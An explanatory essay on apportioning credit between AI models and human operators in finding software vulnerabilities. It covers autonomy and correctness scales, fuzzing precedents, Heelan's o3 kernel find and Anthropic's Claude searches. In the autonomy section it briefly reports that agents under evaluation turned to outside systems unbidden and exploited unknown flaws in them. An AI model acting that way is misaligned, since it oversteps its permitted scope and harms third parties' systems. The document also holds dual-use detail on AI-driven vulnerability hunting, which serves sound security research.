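# Apportioning credit between AI systems and human operators in vulnerability discovery

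## How software flaws are found, and where people come in

Vulnerability discovery is the search for mistakes in software that an attacker could use. Security researchers do it by reading code, experimenting with running programs and using automated tools. Since about 2024 they have given a growing share of this work to large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text and code. Accounts of an AI system that "found" a flaw often leave out the people who chose the program, built the software around the model and discarded its false alarms. Who deserves the credit became a prominent question in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, almost always without human intervention. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the published evidence, found that reports of AI capability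 range from flagging suspicious code to delivering an accepted fix, and that they "differ in how much a human contributed".

### The basic terms

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the rulebook for the main public catalog of vulnerabilities, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm its confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attacker could use one to read secrets, change data or stop a service. Vulnerabilities, or flaws for short, are a narrower category than bugs, because most programs contain mistakes that annoy users but are of no use to an attacker.

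A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about when someone finds it. The name refers to the number of days the vendor has known about the flaw. RAND's study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* uses the term slightly more broadly, for any flaw without a publicly released fix, even if the vendor already knows about it. An exploit is a program or procedure that turns a flaw into a working attack. A proof of concept is an input or script that only triggers the flaw, to show that it is real.

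A flaw reported by a tool or a model is only a candidate until it is confirmed, and a candidate that turns out not to be a flaw is a false positive. Machines can confirm one large family of flaws, called memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should leave alone. Crash detectors such as AddressSanitizer catch these errors as the program runs, but they don't catch other kinds of flaws. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, give the example of a missing authorization check. The program runs normally but lets the wrong person in, so whoever judges the candidate has to know what the developers intended. Sorting candidates by whether they are real and how serious they are is called triage. Lbath and colleagues explain that older tools produced so many false positives that triage still required human experts.

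A language model on its own takes in and produces text. The harness, which many writers call a scaffold, is the software that feeds the model code, gives it tools, repeats runs and collects the results. A run is one attempt, from the model's first instruction to its final report. The operator is the person or team that sets the model to work and handles what it returns.

Once a flaw becomes public, it normally receives a CVE record, an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalog with an identifier such as CVE-2024-9143. An organization authorized to assign these identifiers, often the software's own supplier, writes the record. The catalog exists so that different parties can be sure they are discussing the same flaw, and naming the discoverer is incidental to that purpose.

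### The stages of a search

*The Industrial Age of Hacking*, by Nosco, Marrero and colleagues from the US armed forces and the National Security Agency, describes the stages hackers followed when searching for flaws with automated tools but without language models. Bajaj and colleagues, at Arizona State University, describe a similar sequence in which AI agents (models that plan, use tools and react to the results) do much of the work. The two accounts divide the process differently, but the same seven steps fit both.

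| Stage | What a person may do | What a model may do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Pick a program for its importance or the odds of success | Pick its own target, so far in few cases |
| Set up a running copy | Build the program, connect devices | Write build files, install and start the program |
| Narrow the code | Name modules or types of flaw | Map where outside input enters |
| Spot a flaw | Read the code, follow up a lead | Read the code, propose candidates |
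| Confirm it | Demand a test, repeat it by hand | Write and run a proof of concept |
| Judge its severity | Decide what an attacker would really gain | Sort candidates by who could reach them |
| Report it | Contact the maintainers, answer questions | Draft the report, suggest a fix |

The target is the program, or part of a program, that the search will cover. Nosco and colleagues treat the choice of target as an investment with expected profit P = (L × V) − (T × S), where L is the likelihood of success, V is its value, T is the time the search will take and S is the skill it requires. Setting up a running copy is often a chore, but any search that involves testing needs one. Nosco and colleagues give the example of a browser that would not compile until a hacker supplied a missing library. In Bajaj and colleagues' work on web applications, agents deployed the local copies themselves.

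Credit for narrowing the search is harder to assign, because an operator's hints about where to look, or what to look for, can help a model a little or a lot. For XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems, Bajaj and colleagues paired each module they cared about with each type of flaw and prompted the model with the combinations. In one case, the model read the code and found a check with a reversed comparison, directly below a comment that gave the correct rule. The mistake shipped in September 2023, and Apple fixed it in March 2026. The team calls it trivial to identify for someone who is looking at the right code and knows what to look for, which suggests that a fair part of the achievement was narrowing the search to that code and that type of flaw.

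Confirming a flaw also involves both AI and human work. An agent examining firmware, the software inside devices, reported that a product used blank encryption keys for Bluetooth. Its operators insisted on a test. Captured radio traffic showed that the device never activated that code, and the agent withdrew the finding. For such checks, the agent asked its operators to buy a Bluetooth sniffer and suggested brands and models, and a person had to handle the equipment.

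A candidate flaw may have no security impact even when a test reproduces it. Agents gave Bajaj and colleagues more than 200 reports on about 25 web applications, and each report came with a proof of concept that the agents had run. Agents then filtered out half of the reports, and the researchers reviewed the rest by hand and still found many false positives. One report correctly described a workflow that would expose the access keys of several critical applications, but only a developer who already had the organization's credentials could start it, so an attacker would have gained little or nothing. Under the CVE Program's rules, behavior with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability.

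*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a handbook from the vulnerability disclosure coordinator CERT/CC, says that the vendor validates each report and ranks it against the others before preparing a fix. Triage thus happens at least twice, once on the operator's side and once on the maintainers'. Some teams also build an exploit. For one flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, an agent spent two days failing to get past a built-in defense until a human expert worked out a way around it. The agent then completed the remaining steps.

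In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, a researcher at the security company AISLE, makes a related objection that the Mythos announcement presents a chain of separate tasks as one ability. Those tasks are scanning a large body of code, detecting the flaw, triage, patching and sometimes building an exploit. AISLE sells a system of this kind, so it has an interest in the view that the system matters more than the model. The division into tasks does not depend on that interest, though, since Nosco and colleagues drew a similar one before language models were part of the debate.

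### Fuzzing as a precedent

The question of credit is older than language models. Fuzzing means running a program on large amounts of random or semi-random input and watching for crashes. OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing project for open-source software, reported more than 11,000 vulnerabilities in its first eight years.

Before a fuzzer can test a program, somebody has to write a fuzz driver, a short program that passes the fuzzer's random input to a chosen part of the target. (Specialists also call this a harness or a fuzz target, but it is different from the harness around a model.) In the process that Nosco and colleagues describe, hackers write the driver, the machine explores on its own for as long as it is left running, and hackers then decide whether any of the crashes is a vulnerability.

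Google's *Chrome Fuzzer Program Update and How To* (2019) describes how the company credited outside researchers for bugs found by their fuzzers. Researchers could submit fuzzers, which Google ran on its own machines. The machines reported bugs automatically, and the fuzzer's author received the same reward as for a manual report, plus a bonus. Ned Williamson earned over $50,000 with a fuzzer for QUIC, a network protocol in the Chrome browser. His key insight was that the weak code handled messages after decryption. An ordinary fuzzer would rarely reach that code, because random input almost never decrypts into anything valid. Williamson extended the test code to run with encryption switched off.

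He found and reported two critical vulnerabilities with the fuzzer and then handed it over. In the following months Google paid him that reward three more times, because the fuzzer had caught new mistakes soon after Chrome's developers introduced them. He wrote the fuzzer before those mistakes existed and never saw the faulty code until the fuzzer triggered a crash, but few people would call it unfair that he was paid as the discoverer.

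The usual definition of a finder excludes tools. CERT/CC's *Finder* adopts the wording of an international standard, which defines a finder as an "individual or organization" that identifies a potential vulnerability. The same page distinguishes the finder from the reporter, who notifies the vendor and may be someone else.

Language models were first used in fuzzing to do work that people had been doing. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) divides that work into five steps: (1) drafting a driver, (2) fixing the errors that stop it compiling, (3) running it briefly and correcting obvious mistakes, (4) running it for longer and triaging the crashes, and (5) repairing the flaws. In August 2023 a model handled the first two steps. By November 2024 it could carry out the first four, although the team did not yet trust its triage without human review. The model-written drivers exposed 26 new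 vulnerabilities in projects already fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. In the cJSON library, a new driver revealed a flaw in a function that already had a human-written driver.

The best known of the 26 is CVE-2024-9143, in OpenSSL, a library that protects much of the world's internet traffic. Google described it as one of the first vulnerabilities in critical software "discovered by LLMs" (large language models). The model wrote the driver, but a conventional fuzzer produced the crash. Google's phrase is defensible under the Chrome program's custom of treating whoever writes the driver as the discoverer. But a reader who doesn't know this custom could easily picture a model that read OpenSSL's code and noticed the mistake.

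### Three meanings of credit

Credit in these disputes can mean recognition (who is named), causal contribution (whose work the discovery depended on) or evidence (what the discovery shows about the model's abilities). A model can get full credit for a discovery in one sense and very little in another.

Credit is given by custom, and customs vary even within a single project. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.2* names only the tool for CVE-2024-9143, which it lists as found by "Google OSS-Fuzz-Gen". For a serious flaw of June 2026, OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 1.1.1* names Thai Duong of the firm Calif.io "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". The same list credits the flaws that AISLE attributes to its AI system to the company's researchers, without mentioning the AI. The format for CVE records would allow more precision. lmodel's *Enum*, a rendering of that format, has separate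 roles for the finder and for a tool used in the discovery. However, such details are easily lost when records are copied. According to a tally on Openwall (2026), a site for open-source security, 43 records with credits all reached the US National Vulnerability Database, but none kept its credits, because the database has no field for them.

Whether something contributed causally to a discovery depends on what would have happened without it. Google judged that the existing human-written drivers could not have reached the OpenSSL flaw, which had probably been present for two decades, so the model's driver was a real cause. By the same test, the fuzzer also deserves credit, as do the engineers, who built an index of every project so that the model would receive the right definitions and examples. If any of the three had been missing, the crash probably would not have happened in 2024. This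 comparison can show that a contribution was necessary, but not how large a share of the credit it deserves.

For someone who wants to know what a model could do in other hands, credit matters as evidence of the model's abilities. The OpenSSL case is good evidence that a 2024 language model could write and debug a fuzz driver when an automated system supplied the surrounding code and the error messages. It provides very little evidence that the model could have recognized the flaw by reading the code. Later systems have done much more, and Lbath and colleagues grade their autonomy by which part of the work remains with a human. Any inference about a model's abilities still has to start from what the model was given.

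A discovery can also give almost no evidence of ability even when the other two kinds of credit are complete. CERT/CC's examples of people who find vulnerabilities include a five-year-old boy who got into his father's Xbox Live account without the password by holding down the space bar. He was the finder and the discovery was his own doing, but it gives little reason to think he could find another vulnerability.

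## What counts as autonomous discovery

People call very different arrangements autonomous. One operator might pick the code and the type of flaw, leaving the model only to read the code, while another might name a program and come back days later for the report. To tell such cases apart, Lbath and colleagues rate AI systems on a six-level scale, from A0 to A5, based on how much of the work a person still has to do. They took the scale's structure from the levels of driving automation in SAE International's 2021 standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*.

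### The six levels

| Level | What the system does | What a person still does | First shown for discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | The whole task | – |
| A1 | Gives advice | Every action | – |
| A2 | Carries out specified steps | Plans the search and specifies the steps | January 2024 |
| A3 | Plans and runs the task | Prepares each target, or helps when the system gets stuck | October 2024 |
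| A4 | Completes the task on a given target | Names the target | June 2025 |
| A5 | Chooses its own targets and works across many of them over long periods | Nothing within the task | July 2026 |

Discovery is autonomous when no person intervenes between assigning the target and receiving the report. This corresponds to A4 on the scale used by Lbath and colleagues, who separately rate discovering a flaw, validating it, writing a patch and validating the patch. A system can therefore be rated A4 for discovery and lower for patching.

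The line between A2 and A3 depends on who makes the plan. The first model-written fuzz drivers belong at A2, because Google's engineers had designed the process and the model wrote the code for one stage of it. Lbath and colleagues place Big Sleep, an agent built by two Google teams, among the first systems at A3. In 2024 it found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Google Project Zero (2024), one of the two teams, believed this was the first public example of an agent finding such a flaw. The agent could decide how to use a code browser, a debugger and a place to run scripts. But SC Media reported that the researchers had given it an earlier SQLite vulnerability so that it could look for similar mistakes.

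At A4, nobody prepares the individual target in this way or rescues the agent. The rule about rescue closely resembles SAE International's distinction between Level 3 and Level 4 cars. A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions but hands over to a person when something fails, while a Level 4 car must bring itself to a safe stop. A car that can stop itself safely in most situations, but not all, is still Level 3.

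By the same reasoning, the Linux kernel exploit and the Bluetooth test from the work of Bajaj and colleagues belong at A3 for validation, since the agent needed people's help in both. But the kernel expert supplied the missing idea, while the buyers of the Bluetooth sniffer supplied only money and manual labor. Anyone dividing the credit would want to know which kind of help the agent received, and they can't learn that from the level.

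The line between A4 and A5 depends on who chooses the targets. Lbath and colleagues depart here from their model, SAE International's levels of driving automation. SAE leaves the choice of destination out of the driving task at every level, and its Levels 4 and 5 differ only in whether the car is limited to certain conditions. Whether a system reaches A5 depends partly on permission, because an operator who names the target keeps a decision that the system might have been able to make. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI turned to outside systems without human direction and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in them. Lbath and colleagues rate this as A5 and mention similar later events with models from other laboratories.

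### Why a level also requires correct results

Autonomy alone would be easy to achieve. A program could report every function in a codebase as vulnerable without any help, but whoever read its output would have to do the whole search themselves. Lbath and colleagues therefore add a second scale, for correctness. It measures precision, the share of delivered results that the maintainer, the vendor or an independent reviewer confirms.

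At C0 most results fail, and at C1 most hold up. At C2 they hold up as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten where nobody has published a rate for experts. C3 requires the same rate on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years. An autonomy level counts only at C1 or above, so a system that works alone gets no credit for doing so if most of its results fail.

A cutoff at one half is reasonable because it limits how many candidates a reader has to examine. If a share p of the candidates is real, the reader examines 1/p of them on average for each real flaw. That is about 1.1 candidates when nine in ten are real, two when half are, and 20 when only one in twenty is. In the last case, most of the skilled work has moved from the search to the triage. The cutoff is still a convention, and a system just below it differs little from one just above it.

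Precision ignores missed flaws, so a very cautious system could report one certain flaw, miss a hundred others and score perfectly. Lbath and colleagues chose it anyway because every delivered result can be checked, while nobody knows how many flaws a system has missed in real software. Where a source reports the share of known flaws found, they record it separately.

### How Lbath and colleagues applied the scale

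Laboratories have their own capability thresholds but assess them mostly in-house. To compare laboratories, Lbath and colleagues collected 53,057 sources, including research papers, company reports, news stories and forum posts. AI agents did most of the sorting. They read in full the 1,100 sources most likely to affect the results and had to support each value they recorded with a quotation.

The agents then scored 16 cells, one for each combination of the four tasks and four degrees of access. Access ranges from systems available only inside the organization that built them to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Two authors also scored the latest state of each cell and agreed with the agents on the autonomy level of only 10.

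The authors responded by writing down their scoring rules. Under one rule, weak evidence, such as a small sample or a figure found only in secondary press, cannot set a level without further support. The agents rescored everything under the new rules, and the two authors checked every step against its sources. This time they agreed on the highest level in 15 of the 16 cells, and on the level of 107 of the 119 steps they kept. The final map has 128 dated steps, 85 of which rest on direct evidence from real software.

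The first result, 10 out of 16, is the better test of how clear the scale is, and it is not high. The later agreement is weaker evidence because the rules came from the authors' own preferences and the authors were reviewing scores the agents had already assigned. The two authors did agree with each other on 88% of the steps they both rated, so people who share the rules can apply them fairly consistently. The human review was an important safeguard because the scoring agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came out near the top of the map.

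The map shows a steady rise in autonomy. In early 2024, language models mostly carried out single steps in processes that people had designed (A2). Agents that planned the whole task (A3) appeared later that year, and by May 2025 maintainers had confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs reported by one of them, RepoAudit. Discovery reached A4 in June 2025 with XBOW, a commercial agent that tests web applications. The companies concerned accepted most of its reports. Discovery at that level reached expert correctness in August, when a system for Android apps confirmed 97% of the zero-days it reported.

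In May 2026 Mythos Preview reached the same standard on code that specialists had examined for years. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed. Open-weight models reached A4 for discovery in April 2026, when the Chrome team confirmed vulnerabilities reported by an agent running on Kimi K2.5. A published harness used another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on one production codebase, and by October 94.5% of the resulting reports had proved true.

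Unattended discovery is therefore well established. The dates are less certain, because each is the date of the earliest report that met the rules, and a few of the early steps rest on a developer's own account.

### Automation and autonomy

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) borrows a distinction from robotics between automated and autonomous systems. An automated system carries out predefined tasks without human intervention, like a factory robot that makes the same weld thousands of times. An autonomous system must adapt its actions to situations its designers never programmed. An older web scanner crawls a site and flags whatever matches a known pattern, whereas an agent can decide which parts of the site look promising, write a test and interpret the result.

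*A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction, based on adaptive behavior, independent problem-solving and the level of human intervention. A system can meet some of these criteria but not others. For example, a fuzzer may run for weeks without human intervention but never choose a strategy, and an agent that devises a clever strategy may need human approval for every command.

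Some definitions of autonomy depend only on human involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". By this definition, an agent that can only call a calculator is highly autonomous if it works in the background without supervision. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogs failures of AI agents, rates as fully autonomous a simple posting bot from 2022 that picked and published text in a loop without human intervention. It rates a coding agent that issued several consequential commands without approval as only semi-autonomous, because a user had delegated the coding task to it.

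Under Lbath and colleagues' scheme, a system must plan the task to reach A3, and must also work without a person to reach A4. This order is better for assigning credit, because a program that follows fixed steps cannot reach A4 just by running unattended.

An A4 rating leaves open how much of the plan came from the model. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (February 2026) judged that agents for offensive security still largely operated inside workflows that experts had designed. The first A4 results had appeared months earlier, but the two findings are compatible. An expert can decide in advance that the agent will map the program, list suspicious functions and then test each one, and the whole sequence can run with nobody present. The rating applies to the complete system, including the harness. It shows that nobody intervened during the run, but whoever wrote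 the harness may have done part of the planning months earlier.

A low autonomy level is weak evidence that a model needed help. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, because a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action. A cautious operator who intervenes often may produce an A3 report with a model that could have achieved A4.

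### Starting the job and looping over files

Every job has to be started by someone or something, so the need for a initial request does not by itself count against a system's autonomy. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues that request, and allow that this may be another AI system. SAE International, however, does not use "autonomous" to describe driving automation in its standard. It says that even the most advanced driving systems "obey the commands of users" and are not self-governing.

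The content of the opening instruction matters more than who gives it. In *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, Happe and Cito (2025) divide LLM use in security testing into interactive use, where a person delegates one task at a time, and autonomous use. They observe that the two converge as the tasks grow larger, until the whole instruction is to hack a particular system.

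One example shows how much guidance a human operator can put into a prompt. The researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find CVE-2025-37899, a flaw in the Linux kernel's code for sharing files over a network. The full kernel would not fit into the model's input, so he selected part of the file-sharing code. He told the model to look for use-after-free errors, in which a program uses memory after releasing it, and described the module and the threats it faced. He ran the prompt 100 times, and eight runs identified the flaw.

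Heelan chose the code and the type of error before the 100 runs began. Because a person prepared the target, the find is A3 rather than A4, even though he did not need to be present during the runs. The model still had to recognize the flaw in the code it received, which the model that wrote the fuzz driver in the OpenSSL case did not have to do.

Suppose an operator writes a short script that gives a model each file of a program in turn, with the same instruction, and saves the answers. Nobody prepares the files individually or intervenes during the run. Under the definitions of Lbath and colleagues, the system's level depends on what the model does with each file. If the model answers a fixed question, such as whether a given function checks the length of its input, it is performing a specified step and the system is at A2. If it decides for itself what to read, forms a theory and tests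 it, the system can reach A4.

The loop doesn't qualify the system for A5, even if it runs through a thousand programs in a month, because A5 requires the system to choose its own work and the operator fixed the order when writing the script. Covering many targets is easily mistaken for choosing them, because both can produce a long list of findings with no visible human involvement.

### Checking the results afterwards

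Most operators read a model's reports before sending them on, as Google does with Big Sleep. Dataconomy's *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection* (2025) quotes Google spokesperson Kimberly Samra as saying that a human expert is involved before anything is reported, but the agent found and reproduced each vulnerability without human intervention. Lbath and colleagues would accept this description. On their scale, having a person check the results afterwards does not lower the level, because the check is how correctness is measured.

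An expert's review of a finished report should not lower the system's autonomy level. Measuring how often a system is right requires examining its reports, so if examination lowered the level, a system could keep a high rating only as long as nobody tested it. The review also takes place after the system has found the flaw, so it cannot have helped with the discovery.

Mayoral-Vilches disagrees, arguing that review after the fact still keeps a human in the loop and that anyone with the power to veto a result is a working part of the system. On his own scale, which also runs from 0 to 5, systems at Levels 4 and 5 can all plan, scan, exploit and mitigate, but a Level 4 system still needs human oversight. He says no system has reached Level 5. His main example is XBOW, whose makers called it fully autonomous although their security team reviewed its reports before submitting them to HackerOne,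 a platform that passes such reports to companies. His firm, Alias Robotics, develops a competing agent, which he describes as semi-autonomous. Feng and colleagues also treat approval as involvement. In their scheme, an agent whose user acts as an approver ranks one level below one whose user only observes.

Part of this disagreement is about what the rating is for. Mayoral-Vilches worries about customers who buy a tool called autonomous and then stop supervising it. Those customers need to know that the vendor's staff removed the false alarms, since the staff won't be there to do it again. Someone asking whether the model found a particular flaw can mostly ignore the staff's later review.

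His objection does hold when reviewers discard results before anyone counts them. Suppose an agent produces 100 candidates, 40 of them real, and a reviewer forwards only those 40 to the maintainers. Precision over everything the agent produced is 40%, which is C0, so the level doesn't count. Precision over what the maintainers received is 100%, so the same run could rate as an expert performance at A4. When the count comes after the review, the reviewer's check is part of the work rather than a measurement of it.

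This affects the map because the A4 step of June 2025 is based on XBOW's reports, which staff had reviewed before submission. Lbath and colleagues acknowledge this and note that without that step, A4 for discovery would date from August 2025.

The timing of a check also affects the classification. The operators who insisted on testing the supposed Bluetooth flaw were judging a result, as a reviewer would, but they gave their judgment to the agent, and this changed what the agent did next. Because they intervened during the task, the work counts as A3.

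## Choosing the target

Before a model starts work, the operator may have already chosen the project to search, the kind of flaw to look for and the part of the code the model will see. Each choice gives the model some of the operator's knowledge, though how much varies widely.

### What each choice passes on

The choice of project draws mostly on public knowledge. For example, Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4.6 search the Firefox browser for vulnerabilities in early 2026 because hundreds of millions of people use Firefox, and because it is complex and unusually well tested, making it a harder challenge than the software Anthropic had used before. Any security professional could have come up with those reasons.

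Sometimes operators choose a project knowing much more about its likely flaws. Bajaj and colleagues had AI agents rewrite 24 widely used C libraries in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, and then searched the new versions for flaws. They knew which flaws the originals had contained, so they had a good idea of what the search would find, and they gave the searching agents the details. On average, a single pass found several of the old flaws in each library, even though the rewriting agents had been told to avoid them.

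An operator who names a type of flaw may know which mistakes the code is prone to or which are easy to confirm. For example, a file server that handles many connections at once has many chances to release an object that another connection still needs.

Working out which part of the code to read usually takes the most work. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek explains that researchers find flaws by following outside data through a program, and that the flaws tend not to be in obvious security code, such as password storage. This is why exploit developers once had to learn how font-rendering code arranges memory. When Bajaj and colleagues examined Windows drivers, AI agents worked out where a driver accepts input, and people then suggested which of those places to concentrate on. Most of the resulting candidate vulnerabilities were still false positives.

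A well-chosen slice of a program helps a model by indicating where the flaw might be and by giving it less to read. The second benefit doesn't depend on the operator knowing anything, since even a random slice is shorter than the whole program.

### Sean Heelan and the Linux kernel

The best documented example is the flaw that Sean Heelan found with OpenAI's o3 model. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) writes that he had started auditing ksmbd, the kernel's SMB file-sharing code, as a break from building tools around language models. When OpenAI released o3, he decided to test it on flaws he had already found there himself.

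One of these was CVE-2025-37778, a use-after-free error in the code that logs users in through Kerberos, an authentication system. An attacker could reach it over the network. Finding it required connecting several pieces of code, but it was not extremely complicated, and Heelan thought he could talk a colleague through it in ten minutes.

Heelan gave o3 the code that handles a request to set up a session, along with the functions it calls, to a call depth of three. He added the code that receives requests and closes connections because o3 needed it to determine how the data was set up. He wanted a rule that an automated tool could follow, and this one qualifies. But he chose a depth of three because that was the depth needed to include all the code relevant to the known flaw, and someone who didn't know the flaw would have had to guess the number.

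In his prompt, he named the type of flaw, described ksmbd, and urged o3 to report nothing rather than a false positive. He had not tested whether this urging helped, and he compared it to saying a prayer. The model had no tools and could not run the code. In a second test, he gave it the code for every type of SMB request at once.

| | Session setup only | All request types |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 3,300 | About 12,000 |
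| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Runs that found the known flaw | 8 | 1 |
| Runs that reported no flaw | 66 | Not given |
| False positives | 28 | No count; about 50 for each real finding |

The results for the smaller selection add up to 102, and Heelan does not explain why. On the same code, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in three of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 found it in none. Selecting the right code was therefore not enough without a capable model.

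o3's success rate fell from 8% to 1% when it was given nearly four times as much code. The 1% figure is rough, because a single success in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. If both rates are accurate, an operator would need about nine runs for an even chance of finding the flaw with the smaller selection of code, and 69 with the larger one.

A reader would also have gone through more reports for each real finding in the second test, about 50 compared with four or five in the first, where eight of 36 reports were right. Neither test reached the 50% precision that Lbath and colleagues require before an autonomy level counts.

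While reading the output of the second test, Heelan came across a report of a similar flaw that he had not known about, in the code that logs a client out. The first test had concentrated on session setup, so widening the selection of code made this discovery possible, but it also made the known flaw harder to find. All eight successes were on the known flaw, so the 8% success rate does not apply to the new one, and Heelan does not say how many runs reported it.

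The report described two connections attached to the same session, one of which logs out and frees the user's record while the other is still using it. Heelan was well placed to recognize the problem because he had relied on the same feature of SMB for an earlier ksmbd flaw. He had not thought of that feature when he proposed a fix for the Kerberos flaw, and the report showed him that his fix was inadequate. When he went back to the first test, he found that some of o3's reports contained the same mistake, while others avoided it. He doubted that he would have read the reports carefully enough to notice if he had relied on o3 from the start.

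A commenter on Heelan's post argued that Heelan had technically made the discovery himself while reviewing the model's false positives, and that the new flaw's resemblance to the old one was unsurprising. The resemblance matters, because Heelan asked for use-after-free errors in code where he had already found one. But he did not know the new flaw existed, so he could not have told o3 where it was. The model picked it out of 12,000 lines and explained how it worked. The discovery also depended on Heelan's preparation and his reading of the output, and probably would not have happened that month without both.

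*SEC-bench Pro* (2026) tests whether agents can trigger a known error when given the type of flaw and the source files to review. Some of the agents' inputs still crashed the fully patched program, exposing two unknown flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, one of which earned a $20,000 reward. Preparing a target around one flaw can thus lead a model to others that the preparer didn't know about.

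### Which of Heelan's choices a program could now make

Within months, a program took over selecting the code. In *slice*, Caleb Gross describes a tool he tried on the whole ksmbd directory of 58 files and about 26,400 lines. A conventional code-analysis query listed 1,722 places where the code might use an object after freeing it. Limiting the results to a call depth of three left 217. A small language model reduced these to nine, and the larger GPT-5 usually narrowed them to one, the Kerberos flaw. The tool found that flaw in all ten runs, at about $3 each.

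The tool's ten out of ten can't be fairly compared with Heelan's eight out of 100, because GPT-5 was newer than the model Heelan used and each run of the tool made more than 200 calls to a model. Gross also knew which flaw he wanted to find. The standard queries had missed it, so he wrote a broader one that caught it, and he kept Heelan's call depth of three. The program selected the code, but Gross had designed the selection knowing the answer, and he had also chosen the directory and the type of flaw.

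In an October 2025 talk, Gross described having a model rank about 2,700 popular open-source projects as targets. The Linux kernel ranked first. When he repeated the exercise with about 3,000 parts of the kernel, ksmbd ranked near the top. A program could therefore have suggested Heelan's target, though researchers had focused heavily on ksmbd in the preceding year and the ranking may partly reflect their judgment. Gross also said he adjusts the prompt until the ranking looks roughly as he expects, so his expertise still affected the result.

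By 2026, operators could skip most of these choices. Michael Lynch's *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, searched the Linux kernel with the company's coding agent. A short script gave the agent the same request for every source file, adding a hint to look at that file. According to InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026), Carlini had found five kernel vulnerabilities by April.

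A hint that names every file in turn only gives each run a different starting point, so that the agent doesn't keep finding the same flaw. The hint contains no information about where the flaw is, and the request did not name a type of flaw either. Of Heelan's three choices, Carlini made only one, the choice of project. Other systems divide the code differently. *OpenAnt* (2026) is an open-source tool that breaks a codebase into pieces for a model to analyze. In tests on projects that included OpenSSL and WordPress, it found previously unknown flaws.

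Agents can also narrow the search themselves. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues described how Claude Opus 4.6 searched GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files. Fuzzing the program and reading its code had both failed, so the model read the project's history and found an earlier security fix. It then found another call to the same function that still needed the fix. The model found that lead alone, though an expert might have given it as a hint.

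Choosing the project is different. Outside the few A5 cases, people still do it.

### Why so many of the reported flaws are memory errors

Anthropic deliberately concentrated on memory errors in its 2026 searches. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, give four reasons, roughly in order of priority:

1. Developers write operating systems, browsers and other critical software in languages that allow these errors.
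2. People have audited this software so often that the remaining errors are hard to find, which makes them a good test.
3. Crash detectors can easily separate real errors from imaginary ones.
4. The team had long experience with memory corruption, so it could check the results efficiently.

Importance and difficulty would be good reasons for any operator to choose a target, but easy confirmation and the team's expertise also directly improve the results. When Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 112 bug reports from Opus 4.6, all 112 proved to be real bugs. Selection by Anthropic's staff does not explain this, since Mozilla had encouraged them after the first few reports to send everything without validating each crash.

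The Firefox project produced 112 reports and found 22 vulnerabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the reports had no bearing on security.

Bajaj and colleagues also used Opus 4.6, as one of two models, to search web applications, and many false positives survived the agents' own tests. The two projects differed in other ways, so this was not a controlled experiment, but a weaker model is unlikely to explain the false positives. A successful test of a web application may not show what the developers meant to allow.

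Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they lose their near-perfect ability to check results when they search for logic flaws, such as a missing authorization check. Claude Mythos Preview still found such flaws, including ways to log in without a password, so it is not limited to memory errors. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared models with the security company Snyk's own code scanner, and the models' agreement with the scanner also varied by type of flaw.

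The type of flaw chosen as the target can affect the search as well as the checking. Anthropic reports that Claude works best when it can test its own work with another tool, and a crash detector lets it test for memory errors while it is still searching. A high confirmation rate for memory errors therefore comes partly from choosing flaws that the model and its operators can check, and it may not carry over to other types of flaw.

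### Is choosing a target trivial?

Anyone can name the Linux kernel as an important target, or ask a model to suggest one. Ptacek expects even this choice to stop mattering soon. He argues that serious flaws have survived in unglamorous software partly because the few people able to find them spent their time on browsers and other valuable targets. If expert attention becomes abundant, he expects exploit developers to "just aim at everything" instead of choosing carefully.

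But naming the kernel leaves most of the search to do. Bajaj and colleagues put its size at more than 30 million lines, about 2,500 times the amount of code in Heelan's larger test. Covering all of it in pieces that size, with 100 runs on each, would have taken about 250,000 runs. Someone would then have had to read the reports, with perhaps 50 false ones for every real one.

Line counts overstate the difficulty, because an expert would rule out much of the kernel at once, but they do show which of Heelan's decisions narrowed the search most. His 12,000 lines were nearly half of ksmbd, so most of the narrowing came from choosing ksmbd. The fall from eight successes to one suggests that his selection within ksmbd still mattered, and Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* found that newer models also did much better on single functions than on whole files.

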